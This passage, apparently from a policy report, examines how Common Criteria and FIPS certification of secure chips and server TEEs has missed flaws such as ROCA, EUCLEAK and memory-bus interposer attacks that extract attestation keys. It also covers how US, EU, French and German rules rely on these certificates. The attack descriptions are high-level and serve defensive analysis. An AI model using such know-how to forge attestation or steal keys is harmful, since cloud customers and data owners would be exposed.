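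A cloud company could therefore leave a published flaw unpatched for a year, and a customer who relied on Intel's signature alone wouldn't notice. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing numbers that identify each edition, so customers can now insist on a recent one, but they have to choose how recent. If they set a short deadline, operators must patch before any certification body could respond. A longer deadline gives operators time to get the patch certified but leaves the customer exposed in the meantime.

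### How many certified products have known flaws?

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University has searched for published vulnerabilities in all products certified under Common Criteria. For *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software compared each product's vendor, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 products by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

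Researchers found 3,114 vulnerabilities in 362 products, about 7% of the total. The most common type was the buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, and the other 41% were already public. Evaluators have to search public sources at every level, so the laboratories may have missed some of these earlier flaws. But the vendor may have patched others in the certified product, and some may be in parts that the evaluation didn't cover. The certificates rarely contain enough detail to tell which explanation applies.

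The count could be too high, because the software treats every part of a product as certified, or too low, because the database is incomplete. The gap is especially large for smart cards, whose manufacturers seldom report flaws to the database. Smart cards are among the most common certified products, but only 23 of their certificates had a match. The rest of the analysis excludes them.

They then asked whether products at higher levels had fewer or milder flaws during their certificates' validity. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

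| | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation assurance level (EAL)** | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| **Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN)** | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| **Test coverage (ATE_COV)** | −0.03 | −0.33 |

A higher EAL had practically no relationship with the number of flaws, but was moderately associated with less severe ones. The association with severity is unlikely to be due to chance.

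A link between evaluation level and reported flaws could exist even if evaluation had no effect. Companies that pay for a high level may already be more careful developers. Products at high levels may be smaller and simpler, or attract less attention from the researchers who report flaws. The type of product matters too, since a flaw in an operating system can have much worse consequences than one in a device with a single function. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar products from similar companies at different levels, and there are probably too few of them.

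A known flaw rarely seems to end a certificate early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two of those products had a published vulnerability.

They also read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public since certification. One vendor had changed the manual to make sure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were public before the product was first certified. Several updates dismissed flaws as outside the target of evaluation and, for the reasons, referred to impact analysis reports, which are confidential.

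### ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK

Secure chips for identity cards and login devices get much deeper evaluations than TEEs do, but these evaluations have still missed serious flaws, usually in the cryptographic code.

ROCA was a flaw in the German chipmaker Infineon's library for generating RSA keys. The keys had a pattern that made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one, without access to the card. Janovsky and colleagues traced the library to chips that Germany's certification body had certified in 2012. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2017, so it had been present for at least five years. Patel notes that the vulnerability analysis of these chips had included a claim of resistance to attackers with High attack potential.

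The response showed how hard it is to trace a flaw from one certified product to another. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent all EU members a warning that named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards weren't among them because they used the same library on a different chip, under a French certificate. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

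The database links 16 certificates directly to ROCA, and the project's software found another 119 that refer to those 16. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that one vulnerable chip is a direct or indirect component of 77 certified products, and that about a dozen chips support more than 10% of all certified products. These chips tend to have high assurance levels, which makes other vendors more willing to build on them, so a mistake that the evaluators miss can affect many products.

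TPM-FAIL affected trusted platform modules, small chips that store keys in PCs. One from STMicroelectronics took slightly longer to create some signatures than others, and an attacker could use the differences to recover the private key. The chip had both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation. The researchers identified one affected certificate, issued in France in 2018, and the flaw has a 2019 number in the vulnerability database. Janovsky and colleagues later found six certificates covering vulnerable firmware.

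A related flaw called Minerva probably came from a misuse of certified code. An Atmel library offered two sets of functions for the same calculations, one secure and one fast. The library's security target stated that the fast set had no protection against certain side channels. The makers of the Athena IDProtect smart card apparently used the fast set, and their card was also certified. The library's evaluators had done their job, but the card's evaluators seem to have missed that its makers didn't follow the library's documentation.

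EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in September 2024, is the most troubling case for evaluators. Roche measured the electromagnetic signals from an Infineon chip as it created signatures, and recovered the private key of a YubiKey 5. The attack needs physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment. Evaluators at the highest levels look for side channels of this kind, yet Roche estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 such evaluations. Infineon had a patch when he published, but as far as he knew it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Owners of existing YubiKeys couldn't install new firmware in any case.

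Certification bodies don't always require a repair when a vulnerability is found in a certified product. Janovsky and colleagues describe four certificates that were archived together after a vulnerability became known and soon replaced by new ones, based partly on the old evaluations. They also mention vendors that removed the vulnerable function from the certificate's scope instead of fixing it. This can be reasonable when the product can't be updated, but a buyer who sees only that the certificate was renewed may wrongly assume the vulnerability was fixed.

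To catch ageing components, German and Dutch rules require the oldest certificate in a product built from certified parts to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Yet 23% of German smart card certificates relied on a component certificate older than 18 months, compared with 1% of Dutch ones. Some of the German components may have had an unpublished re-assessment.

### Have researchers broken certified phone TEEs?

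Researchers have broken several phone TEEs whose makers also hold certificates, but the version they attacked is often not the certified one.

In *Unearthing the TrustedCore* (2020), Busch, Westphal and Müller examined the TEE on older Huawei phones, such as the P9 Lite from 2016 and the P20 Lite from 2018. They could decrypt the keys the TEE protected for Android apps, and they ran their own code inside the secure world. Kvassnes reports that the evaluators of iTrustee v5.0 used a Mate 20, which has a different chip.

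The two systems are clearly related. The certified file still has "trustedcore" in its name, and one of the manuals listed on the certificate is the "TrustedCore Developer Guide". It is unclear how much of the faulty code, if any, remained in the certified version. The research gives good reason to be cautious about Huawei's TEE, but it isn't evidence that the Dutch evaluators missed these flaws.

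In 2017, Beniamini found that many phones using Qualcomm's and Trustonic's systems would still load old trusted apps with known flaws, because the manufacturers hadn't blocked them. An attacker could install the old version of an app and exploit it, even if the owner had the latest update. Trustonic obtained its GlobalPlatform certificate that same year, but GlobalPlatform leaves trusted apps out of the evaluation, so the phones could have had these problems without contradicting the certificate.

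### Memory-bus attacks on server TEEs

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that read or interfere with the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attacks are meant to defeat the encryption that server TEEs rely on when somebody has physical access to the machine.

| | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
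|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | DDR4 | About $50 | Got around memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| **WireTap** | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server |
| **TEE.fail** | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key behind Intel TDX's attestation, and revived a side channel that AMD had tried to close in SEV-SNP |

Stolen attestation keys are probably the most damaging result. Whoever has one can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE, so customers elsewhere may send it their data. TEE.fail also describes using such keys to run AI workloads outside the protection of NVIDIA's confidential computing.

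*TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the decision to encrypt server TEE memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when it repeats. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack because it changed an input to the encryption on every write. A real fix for servers requires new hardware and can't be delivered as a firmware update.

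AMD and Intel replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. This is consistent with their technical documents, and the attacker has to open the server. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to reach. But the guards work for the data centre's operator, so a customer who accepts the vendors' reply trusts the operator for part of the protection.

*TEE Anchor* proposes to make this trust explicit through "organizational endorsement", in which an organisation vouches for machines. This seems sensible for customers who trust a cloud company but worry about stolen keys, though it doesn't help those who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the company.

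None of the certificates described earlier would have required testing for these attacks. AMD claims no side-channel protection for its FIPS modules, and GlobalPlatform's profile covers only attacks that exploit a victim's device through software. A FIPS algorithm test wouldn't have helped either, because the weakness is that the encrypted output repeats, which can happen even when every output is correct.

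Common Criteria evaluators would have tested for an interposer only if the vendor had claimed resistance to physical probing. The equipment is cheap and would add few points to the attack-potential score, so a vendor would have had a strong incentive not to claim it.

### A software attack on AMD's version numbers

Physical access isn't always necessary. The software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* undermines the version numbers in attestation reports.

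AMD designed the system to survive a flaw in old firmware. The chip combines a root secret with the firmware's version to produce the key that signs reports. Old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version, so a server with old firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. But an attacker who has the root secret can sign a report for any version.

The attack builds on a flaw that AMD disclosed and patched in 2021. The patch can't completely remove the flaw, because the first code the chip runs at startup can't be changed and still accepts the old firmware. The researchers reported the final part of the attack in April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

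This reply is not very convincing, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from an operator who controls the server's firmware, and that operator can install the old version. On Milan, neither a patch nor a stricter attestation policy solves the problem. Even if a certified version existed, customers couldn't verify remotely that a Milan server was running it. The attack has been demonstrated only on Milan, so it may not work on AMD's later processors.

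### What evaluators find before certification

Evaluators can fairly object that this record includes only their failures. If a laboratory finds a serious flaw, the vendor fixes it before the certificate is issued. The public never hears about it, because laboratories have to keep their clients' information confidential and don't publish their technical reports.

Patel found published security targets whose revision histories record changes to the product's boundary during the evaluation. He also describes the flaws that routine tests are designed to catch, such as a device that accepts an invalid digital certificate or an outdated protocol that it claims to reject. In his account, evaluators who get an honest list of a product's components reliably find known vulnerabilities in them. His experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he does not estimate how often each kind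 of failure occurs.

Reviews outside the certification schemes also suggest that early inspection is worthwhile. Before AMD released SEV-SNP, AMD and Google jointly reviewed the security processor's firmware and found multiple vulnerabilities, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Google's later review of Intel TDX also found vulnerabilities. Competent evaluators with access to the same material would presumably find some of the same flaws.

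The objection is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check how much it explains. Some failures also suggest that laboratories miss simple attacks as well as ingenious ones. Patel recalls a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. Patel attributes such gaps partly to the rules, which limit how long laboratories search and what kind of attacker they assume, and partly to the fact that vendors can choose their laboratory.

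Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certification bodies publish the impact analysis reports, name every vulnerability they considered, and explain why a certificate ends. They also want laboratories to describe their tests well enough for others to repeat them. Even a yearly count of the serious flaws that each laboratory found and vendors fixed would make the evaluators' case much easier to judge, without revealing any client's secrets.

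## Which laws and regulators rely on these certificates?

US rules often require a certificate, mostly for cryptography. EU law tends to accept a certificate as one of several ways to show that a product is secure. Authorities in France and Germany doubt that confidential computing can keep data from a hostile cloud provider, but missing certificates are only a small part of their reasoning.

| Rule | What it requires | Role of a certificate |
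|---|---|---|
| **US federal use of FIPS 140** | Validated cryptography wherever an agency requires cryptographic protection | Demanded |
| **FedRAMP (cloud services for US agencies)** | Validated modules, or updates derived from them | Demanded for Class D, recommended for C, optional for A and B |
| **US defence contracts** | Validated cryptography for controlled unclassified information | Demanded |
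| **US national-security systems** | Commercial security products that meet NIAP's requirements | Demanded |
| **US voting systems** | A cryptographic module on the CMVP's active list | Demanded, with exceptions for applications made before 2027 |
| **EU Cybersecurity Act** | Nothing from vendors, but it provides the framework for the EUCC | Voluntary |
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act** | A security assessment of products, including processors with TEEs | Accepted as evidence, and the Commission may demand one for critical products |
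| **EU identity wallets** | Certification of each wallet | Demanded for the wallet |
| **Germany's C5:2026 cloud criteria** | Hardware TEEs and remote attestation for confidential computing | TEEs named, product certificates apparently not demanded |

### US agencies and their suppliers

According to NIST, every US federal agency must use validated cryptography if it specifies that information must be cryptographically protected. If the cryptography is not validated, the data counts as "unprotected plaintext". Canadian federal agencies accept the same validated modules for what Canada calls designated information.

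FIPS 140 doesn't require an agency to encrypt data in memory. An agency could run a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Genoa servers, encrypt its disks and network traffic with a validated module inside the virtual machine, and treat SEV-SNP's memory encryption as an extra. It would have a problem only if it had specified that memory must be encrypted, because the Genoa certificate doesn't cover memory encryption.

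Defence contractors have a similar duty under their contracts. The Pentagon applies NIST's Special Publication 800-171 to contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Under requirement 3.13.11 of its second revision, they must "employ FIPS-validated cryptography" when protecting the confidentiality of that information, so unvalidated memory encryption in a TEE doesn't meet the requirement.

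National-security systems have a stricter rule that covers whole products. Under Policy No. 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems, the commercial security products that protect these systems must meet the requirements of NIAP, the American Common Criteria scheme. The policy can create demand for certified firewalls, which already have profiles, but a confidential virtual machine can't be certified until somebody writes a profile for one.

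### How FedRAMP handles patches

FedRAMP is the federal programme that reviews the security of commercial cloud services for US agencies. Federal rules require its cloud providers to use validated modules and to fix known flaws, and these two requirements can conflict.

FedRAMP (2025) distinguishes between a "validated module stream", where a provider installs only FIPS-validated versions of software, and an "update stream", where it installs the latest version, validated or not. If the validated version has a known flaw and the fixed version is not yet validated, FedRAMP generally prefers the fixed one.

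The policy turns this preference into duties for providers:

- If a newer version would remove a known vulnerability, the provider has to install it promptly where feasible, whether or not it is validated.
- Providers on an update stream have to keep proof that updated major versions went to the CMVP within six months of release.
- A provider that uses an unvalidated module with no validated ancestor needs a written plan for replacing it.
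- Providers may not describe their modules to FedRAMP as "FIPS compliant".

The preference isn't absolute. The old version may be the safer choice if the provider has already blocked the known flaw by other means.

FedRAMP also allows unvalidated cryptography in additional layers of protection, as long as one layer uses a validated module and meets the requirement. The policy refers to the federal controls for encrypting data in transit and in storage, whereas memory encryption in a TEE protects data in use. A provider could probably document SEV-SNP or TDX as an additional layer and meet the FIPS requirement with the software inside the virtual machine.

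Newer FedRAMP rules, launched in June 2026, divide cloud services into classes. Under *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), Class D providers must use validated modules or their update streams to protect federal customer data. Class C providers should do so, and Class A and B providers may. Providers in Classes B to D must document which modules they use and whether each is validated. The rules become compulsory for existing services from 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

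FedRAMP's optional rule for Classes A and B is hard to reconcile with NIST's view. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as equivalent to plaintext, with no exception for low-risk cloud services. An agency that puts data on a Class B service and requires encryption could therefore satisfy FedRAMP's rule but not NIST's.

In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) answered providers whose FIPS 140-2 modules were about to become historical while the replacements were still waiting for certificates. It gave them three options:

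1. Move to a FIPS 140-3 module that already has a certificate.
2. Stay on the historical module and record this as an open vulnerability.
3. Move early to the module that is still in the queue, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP left the choice and the risk to the provider, and added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". (It also called the module in the third option "140-3 compliant", although its own policy forbids providers to use such terms.)

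The "vulnerability" that the provider records here is the lack of a current certificate, which is a somewhat artificial use of the term. These entries give agencies useful information, but a long list of them could distract agencies from vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit.

### Voting machines with expired certificates

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has a simpler rule, which it had to relax in 2026. Its decision RFI 2026-01 requires voting systems to use cryptographic modules with active FIPS validations. A manufacturer might have designed a voting machine around an active FIPS 140-2 module and sent it for testing, only for the module to become historical before the tests finished.

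The manufacturer could not restore the module's status because the CMVP no longer accepts historical FIPS 140-2 modules for re-evaluation. Replacing the module would be expensive and slow. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules*, issued on 23 June 2026, therefore allows exceptions for systems submitted before 1 January 2027.

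A manufacturer that wants an exception must justify it in writing, explain which alternatives it considered and show that the module's algorithms still meet NIST's current standards. The testing laboratory checks that the module is properly integrated and recommends whether to accept it. The EAC then decides in coordination with NIST, taking into account what the module does in the voting system.

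The EAC handles expired certificates sensibly by considering the module's algorithms and its function in the machine, which are better guides to security than its position on a list.

The exception is narrow, however. From 1 January 2027, every new application needs an active module. The memo also doesn't cover a FIPS 140-3 module that reaches its sunset date during testing, which is a particular risk for modules with two-year interim certificates, but the CMVP can still re-evaluate those modules, so their manufacturers have a way to restore active status.

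### Certification under the EU Cybersecurity Act

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created the framework for European certification schemes, including the EUCC. The act doesn't generally require vendors to certify anything, and a later law describes the framework as voluntary. The Commission did not adopt the EUCC until January 2024, almost five years after the act.

Under a proposed replacement for the EU's Cybersecurity Act, new certification schemes would be ready within 12 months by default, and ENISA would manage them, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). Certification would remain voluntary, but businesses could use it to show that they comply with other EU laws. The proposal doesn't promise a scheme for confidential computing, but if it works, one might arrive sooner than under the current process.

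The proposal also deals with risky foreign suppliers. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, reported on 3 December that member states had abandoned a provision to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Such a designation could have mattered to Chinese makers of TEEs, because a Common Criteria certificate covers a product and provides little information about the government its manufacturer answers to.

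Identity wallets are an exception to the voluntary approach. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, which people can use on their phones to prove who they are. It also requires independent bodies to certify each wallet. A certificate for the phone's TEE might help show that the wallet is secure, but it wouldn't replace the wallet's own certificate.

### Where the Cyber Resilience Act puts secure processors

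The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. As adopted, it applies in full from December 2027. Under Article 6, manufacturers may sell a product only if it meets those requirements when its owner has installed any necessary security updates. Most certificates do not cover the product with those updates installed.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The act has stricter procedures for "important" products, in classes I and II, and for "critical" ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes what belongs in each group, and it names TEEs explicitly:

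| Group | Relevant products | How the manufacturer shows that the product complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Important, class I** | Processors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security functions such as a "trusted execution environment" | Self-assessment if it fully applies a suitable European standard, common specification or certification scheme; otherwise an outside assessment |
| **Important, class II** | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers designed for AVA_VAN.2 or .3; hypervisors | An outside assessment or a European certificate at "substantial" or above |
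| **Critical** | Secure elements designed for AVA_VAN.4 or above; hardware security modules; payment terminals | A European certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise the same options as class II |

AMD's EPYC and Intel's Xeon server processors seem to fit class I. Their makers don't need a Common Criteria certificate to sell them in the EU. But a European certificate counts as evidence that a product meets the requirements the certificate covers, and one at the "substantial" level or above can replace an outside assessment of those requirements.

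The Commission sorts products here by AVA_VAN level, a widely used measure of resistance to attack. A chip falls into class II if its manufacturer designed it to resist tampering at AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3, whether or not a laboratory has tested it at that level.

This gives manufacturers an incentive to claim less resistance to attack, because a weaker claim gets a lighter check. Suppose two companies make server processors with similar TEEs. One designs its chip to resist tampering at AVA_VAN.3, so the chip goes into class II and needs an outside assessment or a certificate. The other declares physical attacks out of scope, as AMD and Intel do, so its chip stays in class I and the company can assess it itself once it has a suitable standard to apply.

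Custom chips have no tamper-resistant category. A GPU or AI accelerator with a TEE might count as a custom chip, since the processor category covers chips with "central processing functions". It would then probably stay in class I even if its maker added strong physical protection.

Hypervisors are in class II, so they normally need an outside assessment even when the processor beneath them doesn't. (Open-source hypervisors are exempt if their developers publish the technical documentation.) For a customer of confidential computing, assessing the processor matters more, because the TEE is supposed to work even if the hypervisor is malicious and its protection depends much more on the processor.

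A component's class also doesn't automatically apply to the finished product. A server with a class I processor isn't a class I product for that reason alone, although its manufacturer must still consider the processor's security when assessing the whole machine. Chips that a cloud company builds only for its own data centres, such as Amazon's Nitro cards, may fall outside the act because the company doesn't supply them to anyone.

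Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are only beginning to appear. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A draft for class II chips, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), assumes attackers with low but not negligible ability (AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.3), far less than a determined data-centre operator would have.

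Manufacturers already have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the start of the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties. Under the act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An academic attack such as TEE.fail, which researchers carried out on their own server, wouldn't meet that definition.

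### France's advice on confidential computing

ANSSI, the French agency that certified GlobalPlatform's TEE profile, is sceptical about server TEEs. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where available, because they make many attacks harder. But it says users should not rely on these machines if they consider the cloud provider untrustworthy or potentially hostile.

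Its advice depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | ANSSI's assessment |
|---|---|
| **Another customer on the same server** | Ordinary virtual machines should be adequate, and confidential ones add a useful layer |
| **A malicious administrator** | Confidential computing is the only hardware-based protection on the market, but isn't secure enough against targeted, active attacks |
| **Someone with physical access, such as a malicious provider** | Vendors exclude this attacker, so users need a provider they trust or their own protected hardware |
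| **The chip manufacturer or someone in its supply chain** | Vendors exclude this attacker too |

The paper's summary lists the lack of certificates as one of several limitations. As of October 2025, none of AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA, Intel SGX and Intel TDX had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation. ANSSI had certified several TEEs, but none that could prove to a remote customer what code it was running, and no Common Criteria profile covered that ability. A certificate or profile may have appeared since then. ANSSI asks cloud providers to promote security evaluations of their products.

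Its main objections are practical. Researchers have repeatedly broken these TEEs over the past ten years. Software inside a confidential virtual machine needs hardening against its host, which takes expertise. Customers of confidential virtual machines in the cloud couldn't check everything that ran inside them, because the provider supplied the first firmware to start and often the virtual security chip that recorded the later startup steps.

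A Common Criteria certificate for the processor would help with only some of these problems. Evaluators might find flaws before researchers did, but the evaluation probably wouldn't cover the cloud provider's firmware or physical attacks. ANSSI could therefore reasonably give much the same advice about a certified SEV-SNP.

The advice affects SecNumCloud, ANSSI's scheme for qualifying secure cloud services. Section 19.6 of its requirements covers protection from non-European law, for example when a foreign government orders a provider to hand over data. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing isn't enough by itself to meet that section, so a foreign-owned provider can't meet it just by turning on TDX and claiming that it can't access its customers' data.

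### German data-protection and cloud rules

Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities reached a similar view in June 2025. *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), published by their joint conference, the DSK, recommends the technology as an additional layer of defence, especially against other customers and individual dishonest employees. It rejects the advertising claim that control over the data passes entirely to the customer, and says one should generally assume that the cloud operator has ways to access the data.

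To keep data secret from the operator as an organisation, a system would have to encrypt it at all times with keys that the operator can neither learn nor use. The DSK expects the operator to prove that it could never manipulate the encryption, for instance by replacing the customer's key with its own. It is also wary of the moment when data moves from encrypted storage to encrypted memory, because the system may briefly decrypt it to change keys.

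The authorities accept that the technology can be very valuable if nobody physically attacks the hardware. They question whether a customer can count on that, since the operator could be compelled to give a third party access to the machine or to hand over keys. They don't cite missing certificates as a reason for their doubts. They want vendors to disclose the assumptions behind their security analyses, and users to document why the protection suits their case. A security target could supply part of that documentation, but a certificate alone wouldn't cover the user's own situation.

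The C5 catalogue from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, sets criteria for cloud services, and independent auditors check whether a service meets them. The new version, C5:2026, has 168 criteria, including some for confidential computing, and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*.

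*Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), by the consultancy KolTEQ, summarises the confidential-computing criteria. Providers must use hardware-based TEEs, prevent their own staff from reaching customers' data and keys, update the trusted computing base regularly, and let customers verify the TEE and its code. They must also carry out security reviews and penetration tests. The summary mentions no Common Criteria or FIPS certificate for the processor.

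C5:2026 also grades remote attestation by who controls it, from "weak", where the provider manages the check, to "very strong", where the customer verifies a fully trusted environment. This addresses one of ANSSI's main complaints more directly than a product certificate would, because a provider could install a certified processor and still give its customers only the weak form.

By law, German health-sector organisations that use cloud services have needed a "C5 Type 2 attestation" since 1 July 2025 (Rödl & Partner, 2025). Here, "attestation" means an auditor's report that the provider's controls worked over a period of time, not remote attestation. A German hospital therefore needs evidence about the cloud service, and a certificate for the chip inside the server can't replace it.

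### What the rules mean for AI models

These rules affect AI companies only indirectly. None was written specifically to protect an AI model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

For example, a company that offered a model to US agencies as a Class D service under FedRAMP would have to protect the agencies' prompts and documents with validated cryptography, or an update stream of it. The weights belong to the company, so they are presumably not federal customer data, and FedRAMP doesn't require validated modules where federal systems and information aren't involved. The company could probably use unvalidated software to encrypt copies of the weights stored outside the federal service and still comply.

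NVIDIA's FIPS certificate for the H100 could help such a company if the validated module encrypts agency data on its way to the GPU. Neither the certificate nor FedRAMP's cryptography rules require the company to turn on confidential computing.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to the GPU as a product. The GPU's manufacturer will have to show that the chip meets the act's security requirements, and an EUCC certificate would be one way to do so. These requirements benefit anyone who runs a model on the chip, but the act sets no special requirement for chips that hold valuable model weights.

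### Do mandates produce better evaluations, or only more paperwork?

Supporters of mandates can cite which certifications vendors have paid for. The big chip and cloud companies keep applying for the FIPS certificates that US agencies need, but ANSSI knew of no Common Criteria evaluation of their server TEEs in October 2025. The lack of a protection profile may be part of the reason, but vendors write profiles when customers insist on them.

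The same evidence supports the critics, because vendors tend to certify exactly what the rules require. Federal rules require validated cryptography, so a vendor can comply with a small module, such as AMD's for Genoa, without having the rest of the TEE examined. Extending the FIPS 140 requirement to more buyers would probably lead to more modules of that kind.

FedRAMP's 2025 policy is also good evidence for critics' claim that mandates delay patches. It was written partly to avoid pushing providers towards software with known vulnerabilities. FedRAMP also worried that providers might leave out encryption if the rules for it were too burdensome.

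But FedRAMP's solution suggests that this problem comes from how mandates are written, and that rewriting them can fix it. A provider must start with a validated module but may install fixes immediately, and it must submit major new versions for validation within six months. Vendors still have a reason to pay for the evaluation, and agencies get the patch. The main drawback is that some code runs for a while without an independent check, which seems less risky than running code with a published flaw.

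In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that an update stream doesn't cover algorithms that were absent from the validated module. If an update adds a quantum-resistant algorithm such as ML-KEM, a Class D provider can't count it as validated cryptography. The caution is understandable, since nobody has validated that part of the module, but it creates a difficulty because few validated modules include such algorithms yet. Providers can still add one as an extra layer around validated encryption, though this makes the system more complicated.

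The narrow scope of certificates is harder to fix than slow patching. A government that wants evaluated server TEEs would have to name the property it needs, such as isolation from the hypervisor, and specify whether the data-centre operator counts as an attacker. It would probably also have to help write the protection profile. Article 5 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets EU member states add such security requirements when they buy products for specific purposes, if the requirements are necessary and proportionate.
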